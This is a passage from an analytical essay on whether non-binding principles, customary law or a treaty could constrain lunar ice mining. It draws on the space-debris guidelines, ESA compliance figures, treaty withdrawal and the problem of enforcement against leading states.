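A government that expects its own companies to reach the best craters first might refuse a treaty but still accept non-binding principles. Supporters of such principles think their legal form matters less than it seems, because governments can copy them into the licences they give to companies. If enough governments follow the principles and come to regard them as legally required, they become customary law. Negotiators can also use them later as the draft of a treaty.

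### How the debris guidelines got into licences

Space debris is the most useful precedent, because governments have had a non-binding text on it for almost twenty years and its results are measured. In 2002 a committee of space agencies published guidelines on avoiding leaving debris in orbit. COPUOS based its own version on them, and the General Assembly endorsed that version in 2007, according to ESPI's *A Party for Everyone?* (2024). Under the UN guidelines, operators should release as little debris as possible, prevent explosions and collisions, and avoid destroying satellites on purpose. Under the agencies' guidelines, a dead satellite should also leave low orbit (below 2,000 kilometres) within 25 years.

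Some countries have made international debris guidelines binding on companies. Australia requires anyone applying to send an object into space to submit a debris strategy based on an internationally recognised guideline, such as the UN's. UNOOSA's *Space Debris Mitigation Standards Adopted by States and International Organizations* (2025) has entries for 46 states, but not all of them have binding rules. Algeria and Argentina used their entries to report that they had no national mechanism. China has no entry, though it may still have rules. ESPI, citing the OECD, finds that the number of national measures has grown steadily but that their detail and legal status vary.

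Regulators can also go further than the original text. Advanced Television's *ESA* reports that the US communications regulator (FCC) has cut the 25-year limit to five years for American satellites. In 2023 the FCC fined the broadcaster Dish $150,000 for leaving a retired satellite well short of the disposal orbit it had promised. The fine was small for a large company, but the UN guidelines alone would not have allowed anyone to collect it.

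### How well operators comply

ESA (2026), the European Space Agency, estimates compliance every year from tracking data. The ranges in the last three rows cover different years.

| Objects | Result |
|---|---|
| Satellites under 1,000 kg in low orbit, retired since 2020 | 86 to 99% are in orbits that meet the 25-year limit without further action |
| Satellites over 1,000 kg in low orbit, retired since 2020 | 57% will meet it |
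| Low-orbit satellites that must manoeuvre to meet it, past decade | 5 to 85% succeeded, with a rising trend |
| Rocket stages that must manoeuvre to meet it | 45 to 90% succeeded |
| Satellites in geostationary orbit, past decade | 70 to 90% cleared the orbit successfully |

The first row looks excellent in large part because of big constellations of small satellites. These fly so low that air drag brings most of them down in time, and their operators have commercial reasons to fly low anyway. The third row is a better test of the guidelines, because the operators it covers had to do something they might otherwise have skipped. Their record has improved a great deal. So has that of rocket operators, who now steer over 65% of re-entering stages, up from 10% a decade ago.

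ESA still considers compliance too low. If current trends continue, ESA's index of long-term collision risk will reach four times its first sustainability target. So a non-binding text has changed what companies do, but slowly and not enough to solve the problem it was written for.

### What customary law requires

A rule can also become binding as custom, even if no licence includes it. Under the conclusions annexed to the UN General Assembly's *Identification of customary international law* (2019), the practice behind the rule must be widespread, representative and consistent, but it need not have lasted for any fixed time. A government's decision to license a company counts as practice, as do statutes, official statements and diplomatic protests, but the company's own conduct does not count by itself.

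States must also accept the practice as law, which is difficult when the principles are non-binding. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, explains in its *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* that a practice states feel free to ignore is only a habit. If every signatory of the Artemis Accords respected safety zones for twenty years because it had made a political commitment to do so, even that much practice would not create custom. The signatories would have to say that they respect the zones because the law requires it, for example under the duty of due regard in the Outer Space Treaty.

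States cannot create customary law by passing a resolution, although the resolution may be evidence of what they accept. A state's silence can also be evidence, if the state was able to react and the circumstances called for a reaction. The International Law Commission looks for broad acceptance with little or no objection, and gives particular attention to the states most involved in the activity or most likely to be affected. It adds that this does not mean the most powerful states. For lunar mining, the states that need particular attention clearly include China and the United States, and a country that hopes to mine in 2045 could argue that it should be included too.

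### Have the mining laws already changed custom?

Pershing, in *Interpreting the Outer Space Treaty's Non-Appropriation Principle*, argues that state practice has narrowed the treaty's ban on appropriation. In 1966 the Belgian and French delegates understood the ban to cover private property as well as sovereignty. In 1969 American astronauts brought back Moon rocks, which NASA treated as government property, and the Soviet Union later did the same with its own samples. In 1979 the American delegation said that the words "in place" in the Moon Agreement allowed ownership of extracted material, and nobody objected. The United States and Luxembourg later passed their space mining laws. Pershing concludes that custom now arguably permits miners to own what they extract, and expects economic pressure to extend this to ownership of the ground.

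There has been more practice since Pershing wrote in 2019. In May 2025, for instance, the US Department of Energy agreed to buy lunar helium-3 for delivery by 2029, according to The American Mind's *Space Law for a Space Republic*.

Other governments have objected to the mining laws, however. *A Vital Artery or a Stent Needing Replacement?* (Jakhu and Freeland, 2018) quotes Russia's 2016 statement that the interpretation behind them is "entirely wrong", and a Belgian objection from 2017. (Freeland now chairs the UN working group.) *For All Mankind?* (2023) reports that China has also disputed the Accords' interpretation of permitted use. In *Introductory Note to the Artemis Accords*, Bartóki-Gönczy and Nagy conclude that the Accords as a whole do not reflect existing or emerging custom, because states with a special interest reject parts of them. Other parts, such as the provisions on registration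 and rescue, repeat rules that states already accept.

Pershing's argument seems good for scientific samples, since the countries that have them, including China and Russia, all treat them as theirs to control. It is weak for commercial mining, because states are divided over mined ice in much the same way as they were over fishing waters in a 1951 dispute. The International Court of Justice refused in that dispute to treat a ten-mile limit as general law because some states used it and others used different limits.

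If a customary right to sell ice emerged, Russia could exempt itself as a *persistent objector* by continuing to protest. The United States could exempt itself from a customary limit on extraction in the same way.

A duty to leave half a deposit alone would be much harder to create than a right to mine. Governments build up a right to mine by licensing mines. To create the duty, they would have to hold their companies back repeatedly and say that the law required it, and no government has yet had occasion to do that.

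Practice can also show what an existing treaty means. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *How Private Companies and NASA's Artemis Accords Will Shape the Future* predicts that American licensing decisions will profoundly affect space law in this way. But practice settles a treaty's meaning only if it shows that the parties agree on it, so the objections from Moscow and Brussels are an obstacle here too.

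### From diplomats to legislatures

National laws have nevertheless changed who first decides what the law means. In *Space Resources in the Evolutionary Course of Space Lawmaking*, the lawyer Brian Israel contrasts them with an older pattern, in which diplomats settled the meaning and the legislature then applied it. His example is satellite photography of the Earth. COPUOS argued over it for a decade, and in 1986 the General Assembly unanimously adopted a set of principles. The US Congress then applied those principles to private companies in a 1992 act.

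Congress passed its space mining law while states still disagreed. Brian Israel, who had worked for the State Department and the asteroid-mining company Planetary Resources, thinks that moving the decision to a legislature changes whose views count. Companies have to lobby the foreign ministry's lawyers in treaty talks, but in a legislature those lawyers are one interest group among many, and legislators weigh concern for the treaty against other interests. Some influential companies and legislators wanted Congress to recognise ownership of resources still in the ground. Congress did not, and Israel considers both the American and the Luxembourg laws compatible with the treaty. He warns that other legislatures might be less careful.

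He does not expect this to last for ever. Once large-scale mining becomes realistic, he thinks, states' interests may converge enough for a new multilateral agreement, and they could then revise their national laws to match. Such an agreement is plausible on site boundaries and on recognising one another's property, which miners want, but less plausible on limits and shared revenue, because large-scale mining would give some governments more to lose.

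Non-binding principles on space have also rarely led to treaties. The General Assembly adopted five sets of declarations or principles between 1963 and 1996, and only the 1963 declaration led to one. The 1986 principles were still of some use, since they reached American companies without a treaty. But Sandler (2025), in *Governing Outer Space*, sees no viable way at present to turn even widely accepted norms into binding law, and considers treaties the only rules that spacefaring nations consistently observe. This comparison is a little unfair to non-binding texts, because governments tend to sign treaties they already expect to keep.

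### Clearing an orbit is cheaper than leaving ice behind

The main objection to relying on the debris precedent is that debris rules require little of operators. An operator retiring a geostationary satellite should raise it by at least 200 kilometres, which uses about as much fuel as three more months of service. If the satellite earns $40 million a year, the lost service costs about $10 million. In return, the operator keeps its own position clear for a replacement, and its neighbours keep their retired satellites out of its way.

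Suppose the ice in a crater would bring a profit of $10 billion and, under UN principles, no company should take more than half. If it complied, the first company to arrive would give up $5 billion to a rival. In return it might get goodwill, or restraint from the same rival at another crater, but nothing as certain as a clear orbit.

Governments have already ignored the debris guidelines when they had strong reasons to. In November 2021 Russia tested a weapon on one of its own old satellites, breaking it into more than 1,500 trackable pieces. The crew of the International Space Station, including two Russians, had to take shelter. Other governments condemned the test but had no way to penalise it under the guidelines.

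Supporters of non-binding rules can answer that much of what the UN working group is negotiating resembles debris control. Every operator gains if its neighbours announce their landings and limit the dust they spread. Principles on giving notice, sharing data and keeping a distance might therefore hold fairly well after mining becomes profitable. I don't expect a voluntary cap on extraction to hold for long at a crater worth billions, unless the leading company's own government has written the cap into the licence and has its own reason to keep it there.

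### Leaving a treaty

A treaty would not necessarily restrain the leading state either, because Article XVI of the Outer Space Treaty lets a state withdraw on a year's notice without giving a reason.

An article in The American Mind, a conservative magazine, argues for withdrawing from the Outer Space Treaty so that the United States could claim territory on the Moon and lease it to miners, much as it leases federal land. The article argues that the president could withdraw on his own authority, because the Supreme Court has treated such decisions as political and nobody stopped President Bush from leaving a missile treaty with Russia. The Constitution does not say how the country leaves a treaty, as SpaceDaily noted in January 2026, when President Trump was withdrawing from the UN climate convention that the Senate had approved in 1992.

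States sometimes leave treaties when compliance becomes expensive. In December 2011, Canada gave a year's notice that it was leaving the Kyoto Protocol, which set binding limits on greenhouse gas emissions. Its environment minister said staying in would cost about C$14 billion.

In principle, the ban on appropriation would still bind a country that had left the Outer Space Treaty if the ban is also customary law, as most lawyers believe. After accepting the rule for six decades, the country could hardly claim exemption as a persistent objector. But Jakhu and Freeland warn that custom is difficult to prove, especially after a major space power has withdrawn. Part of the difficulty is that obeying a treaty is not by itself evidence of custom. Almost every country able to reach the Moon is a party, so their restraint may show only that they were complying with the treaty. Perry (2017), in *The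 Customary Status of the Outer Space Treaty*, adds that the negotiating records show no consensus that the treaty's rules were already custom, and doubts that all of them are custom now. Pennington (2026), in *I Will Make It Legal*, examines whether the treaty's core principles would survive a withdrawal.

I think the United States has little reason to leave the Outer Space Treaty now. It reads the treaty as already allowing American companies to mine. Leaving would invite China to claim territory too, and would undermine the Artemis Accords, which rest on the treaty. A new treaty with real limits on extraction would be more tempting to quit, and a government could quit it while staying in the old one.

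Even so, a year's notice would give other governments time to protest, bargain or send their own machines. It would help less against a fleet of robots that doubled every three months, because the fleet would be sixteen times as large when the notice ran out. Negotiators could ask for five years' notice, but the countries whose agreement they most need would probably refuse.

### What a violator would face

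| Form of rule | If a company breaks it | If a state breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-binding principles | Nothing, unless its licence includes them | Criticism, and rivals who stop complying |
| Licence condition | A fine or loss of the licence | The state can change its own condition |
| Customary law | Depends on its national law | A legal claim, after an argument over whether the rule exists |
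| Treaty | Penalties in the national law that applies it | A legal claim on firmer ground, and any sanctions the treaty provides |

NTI's *Outer Space Treaty* notes that the treaty has no specific compliance measures. A government could bring a case to the International Court of Justice only if the other side consented, and China, Russia and the United States have not given the court general consent in advance.

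Even a ruling may not change what a powerful state does. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled against the United States for supporting rebels in Nicaragua, and the United States vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. In 2016 an arbitral tribunal acting under a convention that China had ratified rejected most of China's claims in the South China Sea. China refused to accept the decision.

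The most practical penalty for a leading state may be reciprocity. If the United States ignores the safety zone around a Chinese mine, China can ignore the zones around American mines. This works about as well under non-binding principles as under a treaty when both countries have mines, but it gives no leverage to a country that has none.

A treaty can do more for such a country by getting its members to refuse to buy from companies that break the rules. Suppose a crater holds 100 tonnes of ice and a treaty lets the first company take 50. If the company obeys, it can sell 50 tonnes to anyone. If it takes all 100 and members refuse to buy from it, breaking the rule pays only if non-members want more than 50. A boycott could work well if most customers were in member countries, but not against a company that sold mainly to NASA.

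A company's compliance therefore depends on whether its own government has put the rule in its licence. A treaty would constrain a leading state more than a set of principles would, but the difference is smaller than the word "binding" suggests.

### Experience or accomplished fact?

The Accords' signatories expect to learn from practice which rules are needed, and have promised to share the lessons at COPUOS. Bartóki-Gönczy and Nagy report that in 2022 the head of the French space agency said the ideas discussed under the Accords should be the basis for later UN talks. Critics could cite this remark as proof that the UN will be asked to approve what a few countries have already decided.

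The critics have a strong historical example in the continental shelf. In 1945 President Truman unilaterally declared that the United States controlled the resources of the shelf off its coasts. Other coastal states made similar or larger claims, and in 1958 a convention made coastal states' rights over the shelf a treaty rule. Countries without a coast got no share of the shelf's oil.

The 1986 principles on satellite photography are a more mixed case. Many developing countries had wanted a right to refuse before anyone photographed their territory. American satellites had been taking such pictures for 14 years by 1986, and the principles left out that right. They did give the photographed countries access to the images on reasonable terms. Latecomers have also won concessions after a first-come system was in place. For example, the International Telecommunication Union reserves orbital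 positions for countries without satellites.

Early practice seems most useful for technical rules. If two mines 500 metres apart keep ruining each other's filters, the next pair can work a kilometre apart without anyone losing a property right. Rules on ownership and access to sites are different, because each licence gives a company and a government an interest to defend. Pershing wants states to set up an international leasing system before those interests form.

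A government could stay free to adopt later international rules by stating in each licence that those rules will apply to the mine, so that the company could not demand compensation when they took effect. Objecting governments can protect their position even more easily, by repeating their objections every year.

How much this matters depends on how quickly mining grows. If the first mines stay small for twenty years, governments can learn from them while most deposits are still untouched. But if a fleet can go from 10 tonnes to clearing a crater's best ice in about three years, the first crater's best ice would be gone at about the time governments learned how far apart to put the mines.
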